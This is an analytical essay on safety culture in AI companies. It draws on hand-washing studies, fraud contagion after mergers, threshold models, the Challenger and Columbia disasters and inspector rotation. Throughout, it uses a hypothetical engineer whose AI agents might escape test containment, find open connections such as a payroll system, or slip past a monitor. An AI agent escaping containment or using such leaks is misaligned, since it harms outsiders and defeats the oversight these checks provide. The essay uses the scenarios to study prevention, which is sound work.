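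The law can also put reviewers inside a company. In many heavily regulated factories, quality engineers check every change, however small, against the rules and can veto it. But the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA held a similar position, and the House committee found that Boeing had put undue pressure on them. Inside reviewers probably need some protection from the employer who sets their pay.

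The error budget shows that companies can bind themselves without a regulator. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to the companies' long-term interest in avoiding outages and lost data. They think the pressure has to come from outside when safety conflicts with both a company's short-term and long-term interests. The engineer's test could be either kind of case. A company whose agent escapes may lose customers, which gives it some reason to bind itself. But it may lose very little if the victims are strangers and nobody traces the attack.

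Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators who do not depend on AI developers for money or access and who can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA and the industry. The board does most of its work after a crash, when investigators can usually establish what went wrong and airlines can change their practice before the next flight. Barkett and colleagues fear that an AI failure might be so large that nobody could recover from it or understand it. To prevent such a failure, outside evaluators would need the power to stop a test before it starts.

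## Whether caution spreads between colleagues

The case for shared culture depends on people copying the care their colleagues take. Suppose the engineer usually starts her agent tests without asking anyone to check the containment, and a reorganisation moves her to a team where everybody asks for a check. If caution spreads, she will soon ask too. If it doesn't, the company must hire careful people one by one or make the check a rule. And if haste spreads more easily than caution, her arrival could make the team less careful.

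### How caution could pass from one person to another

The simplest way for caution to spread is by copying. In her first week, the engineer sees her new colleagues send their plans to a reviewer, assumes this is how the team runs tests, and does the same without needing an opinion about the danger.

Fear of disapproval may lead her to ask for the check even if she thinks it is pointless, because her teammates would think less of her if they found out she had skipped it. This works only as long as they might find out, so at midnight, with nobody else online, she may go back to her old habit.

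She may also take her cue from her manager. The psychologist Dov Zohar (2014) argues that workers often judge how much safety matters from safety messages in everyday talk about work. A supervisor might say "Take a break if you're tired" or "This job must be completed on time". Zohar calls these messages weak and transient, and thinks workers also notice what a supervisor leaves out. If the engineer's manager asks every morning when the test will finish and never asks about containment, the team will probably conclude that containment matters less than finishing on time. A manager can make ten people more careful in this way even if none of them influences the others.

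Finally, the engineer can learn from a colleague's near miss. Suppose the colleague discovers that his agent found an open connection to the payroll system overnight but happened not to use it. If he tells the team at lunch, she learns about a danger she had never considered. This seems the route most likely to keep her careful when she works alone, because it changes what she believes about the risk. But it requires him to be willing to admit what happened.

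### Why a careful team doesn't prove that caution spread

Suppose nine of the ten engineers in one team always ask for a containment check, but only four of the ten in another team do. The engineers in the first team may have copied each other, or the team may have hired careful people. Their manager may also insist on the checks, in which case they could all be obeying her without being influenced by each other. Or the first team may test agents that write malicious code, which would make almost anybody careful.

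Researchers who study dishonesty also find it hard to tell whether behaviour spreads between colleagues. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham explain in their working paper *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2015) that colleagues may behave alike because they influence each other, because similar people choose to work together, or because they are responding to the same surroundings. Gerken told the University of Kentucky in *Gatton prof finds financial fraud can be contagious* that contagion is typically hard to separate from a "birds of a feather" explanation. Several explanations can also be true at once. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists individual characteristics, co-workers' influence and the firm's effects among the main causes of financial misconduct.

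To show that caution spreads, researchers need to find people who got new colleagues for reasons unrelated to how careful anyone was, and compare them with similar people who got different colleagues. Ideally, researchers would also follow these people when they work alone or move to another team. An engineer who still asks for checks a year after leaving a careful team has changed more than one who asked only while her teammates were around.

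### Why similar teams can end up far apart

Even when people do influence each other, the result can depend on a small difference in who is in the group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In the model, each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of other people who must do something before that person will do it too. His main illustration was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join in. The model applies to any yes-or-no choice whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make it.

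Speaking up about a danger is a choice of this kind, since it is usually harder to be the only person objecting than to be the fifth. Imagine ten engineers who all have doubts about a planned launch, each with a different threshold from 0 to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 objects even though nobody else has. That one objection is enough for the engineer with threshold 1 to object, the two together are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have objected.

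If someone slightly more hesitant, with a threshold of 2, replaces the engineer whose threshold is 1, the engineer with threshold 0 still objects. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people to object first, so the meeting ends with one objection.

In Granovetter's model, let F(k) be the number of engineers whose threshold is k or lower. If k people have spoken by the end of one round, F(k) will have spoken by the end of the next, and the process stops when F(k) equals k. In the original team, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and so on up to F(9), which is 10. In the changed team, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the process stops after one person has spoken.

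Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a more extreme case: if everyone is willing to go second but nobody is willing to go first, nobody acts, however strongly the group feels. The table shows these cases for teams of ten.

| Team | Thresholds | Average threshold | Engineers who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
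| One engineer more hesitant | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Everyone willing to go second | ten engineers at 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One willing to go first | one at 0, nine at 1 | 0.9 | 10 |

Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". An executive who hears ten objections from one team and one from another might decide that the first team has a strong safety culture and the second a weak one, even though the only difference between them is that one person is slightly more hesitant. The silent team in the third row is much more willing to object than the team in the first row, where everyone spoke. A manager could partly avoid this mistake by asking all the engineers to write down their doubts before anyone speaks.

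Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter did not test the model on real groups in his original article, and that the model assumes people know exactly when they will act. In their simulations, people sometimes act before others have reached their threshold and sometimes hang back after. A little of this randomness made the groups' behaviour more predictable. For example, in the team that got stuck after one objection, if either engineer with a threshold of 2 voices her doubts early, two people have spoken, and everyone else follows in turn. In the simulations, the effect was much stronger in larger groups, so a team of ten would probably benefit less than a crowd.

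The model also doesn't assume that people change their opinions. An engineer with a threshold of 5 objects after five colleagues have done so because their objections make it easier for her to object, and she may be no more worried than before. The same process can lead engineers to skip a containment check. One person skips it, then another, and the team can end up with nobody checking even though most members would have preferred to check.

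### Washing hands beside colleagues

Hand-washing in hospitals is a convenient test of whether caution spreads between colleagues. It takes time that busy staff would rather spend on something else, much of the benefit goes to patients, and researchers can count how often it happens.

Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, watched staff at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago before and after it moved to a new building. Observers followed staff into patients' rooms for 560 encounters and recorded whether they washed their hands when they should have, such as after touching a patient or removing gloves. The researchers compared staff who entered a room alone with those who had colleagues there, adjusting for other differences.

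They reported the comparison as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that people were as likely to wash as those who entered alone, and a lower number means they were less likely. The last column below shows the washing rate each ratio would give if people who entered alone washed half the time.

| Who else was in the room | Occasions | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Would wash |
|---|---|---|---|
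| Nobody | 291 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A peer who washed | 48 | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.3) | 52% |
| A senior who washed | 64 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.3) | 44% |
| A peer who did not wash | 41 | 0.4 (0.2 to 1.0) | 29% |
| A senior who did not wash | 111 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) | 17% |

So carelessness seemed to spread, especially from senior staff, while good examples made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that one careful person will improve a team. But the observers saw only 48 occasions with a peer who washed, and the confidence interval runs from a sizeable fall in the odds of washing to more than a doubling.

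The study also can't show that people copied their colleagues. Colleagues in the same room share the same patient and time pressure, and an emergency could stop all of them from washing. The highest-ranking person in a group had no senior to imitate, yet had an odds ratio of 0.6 for washing, just short of statistical significance. People may therefore wash less on group visits for reasons other than imitation. The observers also did not record names, so they could not adjust for the same careless person appearing several times.

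Staff washed their hands on 36% of occasions after a task but on only 8.5% beforehand, when washing mainly protects the patient. Lankford and colleagues suggest that people wash more when they think they are at risk themselves. Even an established habit of care also seems to depend partly on its surroundings. Washing after a task fell from 53% to 23% in the new building, although it had more sinks. Lankford and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including more patients, temporary nurses and the disruption of working somewhere unfamiliar.

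A later study used sensors instead of human observers. Monsalve, Pemmaraju and colleagues (2014), in *Do Peer Effects Improve Hand Hygiene Adherence among Healthcare Workers?*, gave badges to staff in a 20-bed intensive care unit in Iowa for ten days. The badges recorded how close people were to each other, and dispensers outside the rooms recorded when someone used the alcohol rub. The data covered 47,694 entries to and exits from patients' rooms.

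Staff cleaned their hands on 20.9% of these occasions when alone and 27.9% when a colleague was nearby. Having one colleague nearby raised the rate by about three and a half percentage points, and each additional colleague tended to add less than the one before. The true rates were probably higher, because the sensors didn't count dispensers inside the rooms.

Monsalve and colleagues did more than the Chicago study to rule out selection. Careful people might happen to work in groups, so the researchers compared each worker's own behaviour at different moments in a single shift. Workers had slightly more colleagues around them when they cleaned their hands than when they did not. The same was true across visits to the same room, which helps to rule out the possibility that sicker patients attract both more staff and more care. The sensor data sometimes left it unclear which of several people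 had used a dispenser, but the result held under stricter matching rules.

The study used sensors to record when colleagues were present, but it did not examine whether people cleaned their hands more when those colleagues had cleaned theirs. The result therefore fits fear of disapproval better than copying. It also suggests the effect is brief, because the same people became less careful when their colleagues were out of sight. A teammate at the next desk may make the engineer a little more likely to check, but that gives little reassurance about the test she starts at midnight.

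Staff cleaned their hands less often around other people in the Chicago study and more often in the Iowa study. These findings can both be right if being around other people makes staff a little more careful on average, but watching a senior colleague skip the precaution makes them much less careful. The studies also measured different things, since Lankford and colleagues counted washing at a sink and Monsalve and colleagues counted use of an alcohol dispenser at the door.

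### Dishonest advisers after a merger

The strongest evidence that conduct spreads between colleagues concerns misconduct. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) used mergers between American financial advisory firms to find people who got new colleagues without choosing them.

The working paper explains the method with two imaginary firms, one of which buys the other. Both have branches in Boston and Chicago, and the branches in each city combine after the merger. Suppose that only the buyer's Boston branch has a history of fraud. The purchased firm's Boston advisers now work beside people with that history, and its Chicago advisers do not. Both groups worked for the same firm before the merger and work for the same firm after it, so if the Boston group goes on to commit more fraud, a difference between firms can't be the reason.

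Dimmock and colleagues applied this comparison to 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They measured fraud by customer complaints about conduct such as unauthorised trading or excessive trading to earn commissions, leaving out complaints that the customer withdrew or an arbitration panel dismissed. An adviser was 38% more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if his new colleagues had an above-average record of fraud. About 1.8% of the advisers committed fraud in that period, so the increase is roughly seven more offenders per thousand.

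The researchers tried hard to explain the result away:

- They reassigned the advisers to random branches on paper 5,000 times. None of these imaginary mergers produced an effect as large as the real one.
- They removed all the supervisors from the data, in case lax bosses were responsible. The effect stayed almost the same.
- They checked whether it appeared only among advisers from the purchased firm, who would usually have moved into a branch with the buyer's controls. It was no weaker among the buyer's own advisers.
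- They compared branches of the same firm in the same county, in case local conditions mattered. The effect remained.

The effect also seemed stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, as we would expect if people learn from those they talk to most. This finding is weaker because it passed only a loose test of statistical significance.

Yimfor and Tookes note in *Misconduct Synergies from Mergers* that a merged firm may also monitor and discipline its staff better than the separate firms did. But a change that affected the whole firm would not explain why some branches got worse than others.

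*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a summary for managers, estimates that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through its effect on colleagues. It adds that bad behaviour appears easier to learn than good. Gerken explained to Marketplace (Ben-Achour, *How one shady employee can poison the workplace*, 2018) that an honest adviser may see a colleague earn a bonus by selling aggressively, or receive only a mild punishment when caught, and decide that misconduct is less risky than he had thought. Dishonest advisers who joined honest branches, however, did not improve much.

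If this also holds for caution, a company has more to lose from adding careless people to a careful team than it has to gain from adding careful people to a careless one. But the asymmetry is less certain than the main result. Only 1.14% of the advisers had committed fraud in the three years before a merger, so far fewer of them could improve than could get worse. This would have made an improvement harder to detect than an equally large decline.

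Fraud also differs from haste. An adviser who trades without permission usually knows he is breaking a rule and expects to gain from it. An engineer who skips a check may believe that her containment is sound. She could still learn the same lesson as the adviser if she sees a colleague skip checks and get praised for finishing early.

### Changing what supervisors say

Zohar has changed how supervisors in factories talk about safety, which is easier for researchers than ordering some employees to be careful and waiting to see whether their colleagues copy them.

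In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about their dealings with supervisors. Each week, the researchers told supervisors how often those supervisors had talked to their workers about safety, which showed whether safety took priority over goals such as speed. The supervisors' managers received the same information. In a later presentation, Zohar (2016) lists general safe behaviour and earplug use as the results he measured, and concludes that training supervisors and giving them regular feedback can improve safety performance.

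Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran a lighter version as a randomised trial with 14 paired work groups in a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers. For each supervisor, seven to nine workers told the researchers what the supervisor had said in their most recent conversation. Supervisors in the experimental group then had two individual feedback sessions about how well they combined safety with talk about production, while supervisors in the control group had none. According to *Communication in the Workplace*, changing supervisors' conversations in these two trials improved workers' perceptions of safety and their behaviour.

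Because assignment was random, careful hiring or a more obvious hazard is unlikely to explain the difference. These trials therefore give better evidence of cause and effect than the hand-washing studies, and they concern caution instead of fraud. Two conversations with a supervisor also take very little time, which is encouraging. But the trials show influence passing down from a boss, and each worker may have become careful in response to the same supervisor without affecting the others.

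It is also unclear how long the improvement lasts. Zohar and Polachek gave workers questionnaires eight weeks before and eight weeks after a 12-week programme. Eight weeks is long enough to show that the effect outlasted the day of the feedback, but the results give little evidence of what happens a year later, when supervisors have new deadlines and nobody is asking about their conversations.

In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) counted only a handful of such experiments, most aimed at supervisors. They tried a broader programme with 520 health-care employees in five organisations. Afterwards, safety climate and safe behaviour were both higher in the group that took part than in the comparison group, although the two groups had been similar beforehand. Among participants, scores were higher for those who saw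 real changes to their working procedures and whose supervisors supported the programme. This suggests that talk works better when procedures change too, but employees who already liked the programme may also have described their supervisors more generously.

### Safety climate and accidents

Many more studies have tested whether workplaces with a good safety climate have fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It found that workers' own knowledge and motivation had the strongest relationship with safe behaviour, closely followed by safety climate. Of the factors it examined, the work group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. *How is safety climate formed* (He and colleagues, 2019), a newer meta-analysis of what produces a good climate, calls safety climate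 a robust predictor of safety outcomes, citing several such reviews.

That is good reason to take a team's climate seriously, and it fits the idea that caution is partly a property of groups. It doesn't show that caution spread within them, because careful hiring could produce the same pattern. Injuries could also partly explain the low scores, because workers who have just seen a colleague injured may rate their employer lower.

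The injury figures also have problems. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites an American audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of punishment or of losing a bonus. If frightened workers hide their injuries, their workplace will look safer than it is, and researchers may underestimate how much a good climate helps. A company that counted its own near misses would have the same problem, because a team that reports six may be more careful than a team that reports none.

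### What happens in AI teams

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on software or AI teams, so the evidence there is anecdotal. One engineer, who began a research career in a very large technology company's AI laboratory, recalled in 2022 that mentioning the larger risks of AI was a faux pas, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting. Raising it also seemed rude, because it implied that work they cared about might be harmful, and it marked the speaker as belonging to an unfashionable group. The engineer concluded that most people in the field take their moral cues from social feedback and that good arguments change few minds.

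This is one person's impression, and the group was not working on anything much like AGI. But if it is accurate, fear of disapproval worked against caution there. Any engineer in that laboratory who was privately worried would have had a reason to wait for someone else to raise the concern, as in the team where everyone is willing to go second.

The same engineer thought that people in AI worked hard on fairness because their community already cared about it. Social feedback had apparently made it normal to discuss one kind of harm at work, while keeping another out of lunch conversations.

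## How caution wears away in a group

A team can also grow careless without anyone discouraging caution, because skipping checks saves time and usually seems to do no harm. In the invented company, one test in 20 has a leak in its containment. If an agent finds and uses one leak in ten, an unchecked test has a 1 in 200 chance of causing harm. An engineer who skips the half-day check on 24 tests finishes 12 days sooner than a careful colleague who waits for every check, and has an 89% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. The colleague sees nothing go wrong either, so their manager will probably see two engineers with the same safety record, one of whom works faster.

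The benefit of a shortcut is immediate and visible to everyone, but nobody sees an accident that a check prevented. The careful engineer may still be able to point to a leak that the reviewer caught, since there is a 71% chance that at least one of her 24 tests had one. But her colleagues can reply that the agent would never have used it, and they would be right nine times out of ten.

### The seals on the space shuttle

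The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cold that morning had made the rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, too stiff to hold in hot gas. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an article by a former spacecraft test engineer, recounts that the rockets' engineers had recommended a delay the night before. NASA's managers pushed back until the engineers' own managers agreed to launch.

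In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger back through years of earlier flights and concluded that it was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, but hot gas damaged one on the shuttle's second flight. Engineers looked for the cause and tried remedies such as a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

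Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* describes three kinds of warning that misled the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest remedy had worked. Some were weak, because the damage happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again. Others became routine, and engineers took a familiar pattern of damage as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

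The damage didn't stand out much, because something on the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time to study ambiguous ones thoroughly. No one hid the problem. NASA's formal launch review was adversarial and open to all, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. People who had followed every rule felt sure they had done everything possible for safety.

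### What 24 safe flights could prove

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

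Feynman had reason to side with the engineers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the time the shuttle retired, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

The managers could point to 24 launches without a loss. If the chance of losing a shuttle is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p compatible with the record at 95% confidence. That is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%, which means losing a shuttle on almost one flight in eight.

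A quick approximation, called the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure. For 24 flights, it gives 12.5%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, but it is too rough for very short records. The table gives the exact answers, rounded.

| Trials in a row without failure | Largest failure chance still compatible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
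| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

NASA declared the shuttle "operational", meaning no longer experimental, after its fourth flight. It would have needed about 300,000 flights without a failure to support the managers' estimate of one failure in 100,000 flights from the flight record alone.

The 24 flights shouldn't have changed many minds in either direction, because both sides would have expected all of them to return safely. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was correct, and almost 100% if the managers' figure was correct.

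Near failures are more informative. Feynman pointed out that if the real risk isn't tiny, trouble usually shows up within a reasonable number of flights, as it did with the O-rings. But officials treated the trouble as reassurance. The gas had eroded a ring a third of a radius deep, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

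He found that standards had slipped for the shuttle's main engines too. The aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in the shuttle's engines cracked, NASA gradually moved its certification standard towards counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The calculation also assumes that all trials are alike. Challenger launched in unusual cold, so a longer run of safe flights in warm weather would not have shown that this launch was safe. The engineer at the AI company has the same problem if tonight's agent is more capable than the last 24, because her record is mostly evidence about agents that were worse at finding holes.

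### Pressure towards the edge

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation for why standards tend to slip towards danger, as these did. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the organisation, crossing another gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third can cause an accident. People keep making small changes to how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort, and both pressures move work towards the accident boundary.

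Suppose a containment review takes four hours, and before each product launch someone shortens it by a tenth of its current length. After ten launches it takes 84 minutes, although no single cut was more than 24 minutes.

People often can't see how close the boundary is, because dangerous systems have several defences and losing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose the company has a monitor that stops 19 out of 20 escaping agents, which cuts the chance of harm from an unchecked test from 1 in 200 to 1 in 4,000. If another department switches the monitor off to save money, the risk rises twentyfold. But a team that runs five unchecked tests a month would still go more than three years, on average, before the first harm.

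The two departments may also rely on each other without knowing it. The engineer skips the check because there is a monitor, and the other department thinks the monitor is unnecessary because engineers check. Rasmussen saw this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing. People in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to be efficient, and none could see the whole danger.

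Rasmussen's view gives only limited support to advocates of safety culture. He thought safety campaigns could push people back from the boundary, but only while the campaigns continued. He also doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them and use them up. He thought the most promising approach was to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. An AI company might do this by planting holes in its own containment and showing engineers how often agents find them.

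The model explains accidents well after they have happened, but Rasmussen based it largely on accident investigations. We can't tell from it how fast a particular organisation will drift, or how many drift for a while and then recover.

NASA's later history fits the claim that the counter-pressure has to continue. After Challenger, the agency hired more safety staff, recorded every anomaly and promised that safety would come before the schedule. Then its budget shrank and it cut safety staff again, and each successful mission made the cuts look more reasonable. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Worried engineers had written memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but Vaughan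 found no similar trail of memos about the foam.

Vaughan puts less weight on NASA forgetting than on Congress and the White House, which set ambitious goals without providing enough money for them. She also admits that hindsight is unfair to the reforms, because the accidents they prevented are invisible, like the ones the careful engineer prevents.

### Growing lax in protective suits

Safety practices can drift even without a budget cut. In a second-hand account posted online, someone whose wife worked in a high-containment laboratory described people who handled the COVID virus in positive-pressure suits. They had advanced degrees, and had taken about a month of safety training and passed an exam before they could enter. Yet when a suit indicated that its filter or battery needed replacing, they might put it off. People stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments, and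 there was a rumour that someone had taken a mobile phone inside.

The writer thought the laboratory's staff had become overconfident because nothing bad had happened so far. This anecdote is about one laboratory and comes from someone who didn't work there. If it is accurate, though, it counts against relying on personal consequences alone to keep people careful, since the person wearing a suit would be the first to suffer if it failed.

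### What happens to careful newcomers

Vaughan doubts that hiring careful people would reverse the drift, even though they haven't yet got used to the shortcuts. Newcomers may accept what they find without question, and those who object may give in once they hear the reasoning and learn that "this is the way we do it here".

Experts 1 and 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey warned about conformity and changing values, which suggests they expected something similar to happen to safety-minded people who join AI companies. As a remedy, Expert 1 wanted safety researchers to spend part of their careers at AI companies and part elsewhere. Expert 4 wanted anyone who joins to keep friends who worry about the risk and to keep reading about it, and would advise against joining to learn skills without those precautions. Expert 4 also favoured joining to lobby for safety only if the role was very senior.

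Expert 8, who valued careful people's influence on norms, argued that one more careful researcher speeds up AI progress very little. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher was an increase of 1 in 6,000. Expert 8 thought that having a worried person inside would benefit safety by much more than that.

A simple model shows how both sides could be partly right. In it, nine colleagues think there is a 5% chance that their work will lead to a disaster, and a newcomer thinks the chance is 50%. Each month, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average view of the other nine. After the first month, the newcomer's estimate is 45.5% and each colleague's is 5.5%. Eventually all ten settle at 9.5%. The newcomer has nearly doubled her colleagues' estimate, but her own has fallen by about four fifths.

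Real people don't average their opinions so neatly. They may listen more to senior colleagues, which would help explain why Expert 4 cared so much about rank.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to joining an AI company to influence it, even if that works. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who share his fears should not take jobs at OpenAI or DeepMind that advance AI, whether to build their careers or to improve the company's outlook on safety. He thinks only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people do the dangerous work directly, so each of them matters. He finds it acceptable to take a job doing real safety research at a company the applicant has examined carefully. 80,000 Hours, the charity that runs the podcast, considers the question complicated. It advised in 2024 that the hope of changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it could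 be a bonus.

Refusing to join a company may also affect its culture. Expert 3 argued that taking a job there weakens the message that conscientious people send by staying away. But if they all stay away, the company has to recruit from people who worry less.

### When cautious people leave

A group can become less careful without any of its members becoming less careful. For example, if three engineers in a team of ten always ask for a containment check and the other seven ask half the time, the team checks 65% of its tests. If the three resign and the company replaces them with people like the other seven, the team checks only 50%.

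Caution can disappear much more abruptly when people wait for each other to speak. If Granovetter's evenly spread team loses the one engineer willing to object first, and nobody equally outspoken replaces her, none of the other nine will object either, so the company may lose all ten objections.

Cautious people also have more reason to leave a careless team, because its carelessness bothers them more, as it seems to have bothered David Robinson when he left OpenAI. Their departure can make the team look safer on a survey. If the three who resigned had rated the team's safety climate at 2 out of 5 and the other seven at 4, the average would rise from 3.4 to 4 when they left, assuming their replacements also rated it 4. A company that wants to know whether its culture is improving should therefore also ask the people who left.

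A group can also lose knowledge when people leave. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA failed to keep track of staff cuts at its contractor Boeing while Boeing was relocating work. Vaughan reports that this harmed the technical analysis Boeing later gave NASA about the foam.

### Learning from near misses

One way to slow the decay is to study near misses, events that could have had serious consequences but had few or none. This is difficult because people tend to count them as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers feel safer after such events, even when luck made the difference. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur went on to take more risk (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). So an engineer who hears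 that an agent found a way out but didn't use it may become less careful, unless somebody explains how close it came to causing harm.

Leaders seem to affect whether people recognise near misses. The business researcher Peter Madsen and his colleagues examined records of problems on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News reports that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and emphasised safety over other goals. This gives some support to the case for culture, but the study was observational, so other changes at the same time may explain the result.

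Using data from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but were less able to learn from unfamiliar kinds, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. In 2000, for example, a Southwest Airlines flight came in steeply and fast at Burbank, California, ran off the runway and stopped near a petrol station, after pilots had previously used this approach without trouble. AI companies may find learning harder still, because they have had fewer accidents from which to learn which categories matter.

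Even good data can be ambiguous. In one month, sensors at New York's Kennedy airport recorded eight occasions when aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, out of 148,883 interactions. Memphis had five out of 16,433, a rate more than five times as high. Either Memphis was more dangerous, or its staff were better at handling aircraft close together.

The best way to run a reporting system is also unsettled. The US Defense Department asked the research organisation CNA to examine how the department could improve its own system, and CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) addresses that question.

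### Changing the reviewer

There is more direct evidence that reviewers become less effective when they return to the same place. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared inspections of American medical-device factories with later product recalls. According to DOTmed (2017), their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. An inspector's findings on a first visit predicted future recalls well, but findings on repeat visits were much less predictive. Recall risk also rose with repeat visits by the same inspector, whatever the inspector found. The researchers estimated that rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but they did not test this by rotating them.

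Restaurant inspections in Florida provide similar evidence. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for how strict each inspector was. They attributed this mainly to inspectors paying closer attention on first visits. They also found that restaurants learned what a particular inspector cared about and cleaned up accordingly. An AI team could adapt in the same way to a reviewer who always reads the network settings but never the agent's permissions.

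Reminders may restore some of the lost attention without a change of reviewer. Florida's inspectors detected 11% more violations when the state gave them handheld devices that listed 1,000 possible ones, according to Jin and Lee's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013).

These studies cover official inspectors rather than colleagues, and finding more violations does not necessarily prevent more harm. Rotation also has a drawback when the work is complicated, because a new reviewer may miss a problem that an experienced one would understand. Vaughan suggested that organisations bring in trained outside observers to study their culture and replace them every year, before the observers get used to it too. An AI company could apply this to containment reviews by pairing a reviewer who knows the system with one who has never seen it, and regularly replacing the second reviewer.

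## Whether personal accountability puts caution in the right place

Fresh reviewers help only with the tests that reach them, and in many teams the engineer decides which tests do. A company can try to improve her choices by making her answer for the results. Supporters of personal responsibility expect this to produce selective caution. Whether it does depends on how much of the harm and the delay she bears, and on whether she can recognise a dangerous test.

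### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a harm of size h by p. On average it prevents p × h of harm, so it is worth taking when c < p × h.

Suppose a containment check costs $5,000, mostly in delay, and an escaped agent would do $20 million of damage to the company and outsiders together. For a risky test, the check removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape and so prevents $20,000 of damage on average, which makes it worth doing. For a mild test, it removes a 1 in 10,000 chance and prevents only $2,000 of damage on average, so the test should go ahead without the check.

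The engineer bears only a share b of the check's cost, perhaps as a late night or an annoyed manager, and a share s of the harm. If she considers only her own interests, she asks for the check when b × c < s × p × h. Dividing by s gives (b/s) × c < p × h, so she behaves as though the check cost b/s times its real cost. Her choice is right in every case only if s equals b.

| Whose costs and harms | Cost of the check | Harm prevented, risky test | Harm prevented, mild test | Tests checked |
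|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $5,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | Risky only |
| Hers, if b = 0.2 and s = 0.001 | $1,000 | $20 | $2 | Neither |
| Hers, if b = 0.2 and s = 0.1 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $200 | Risky only |
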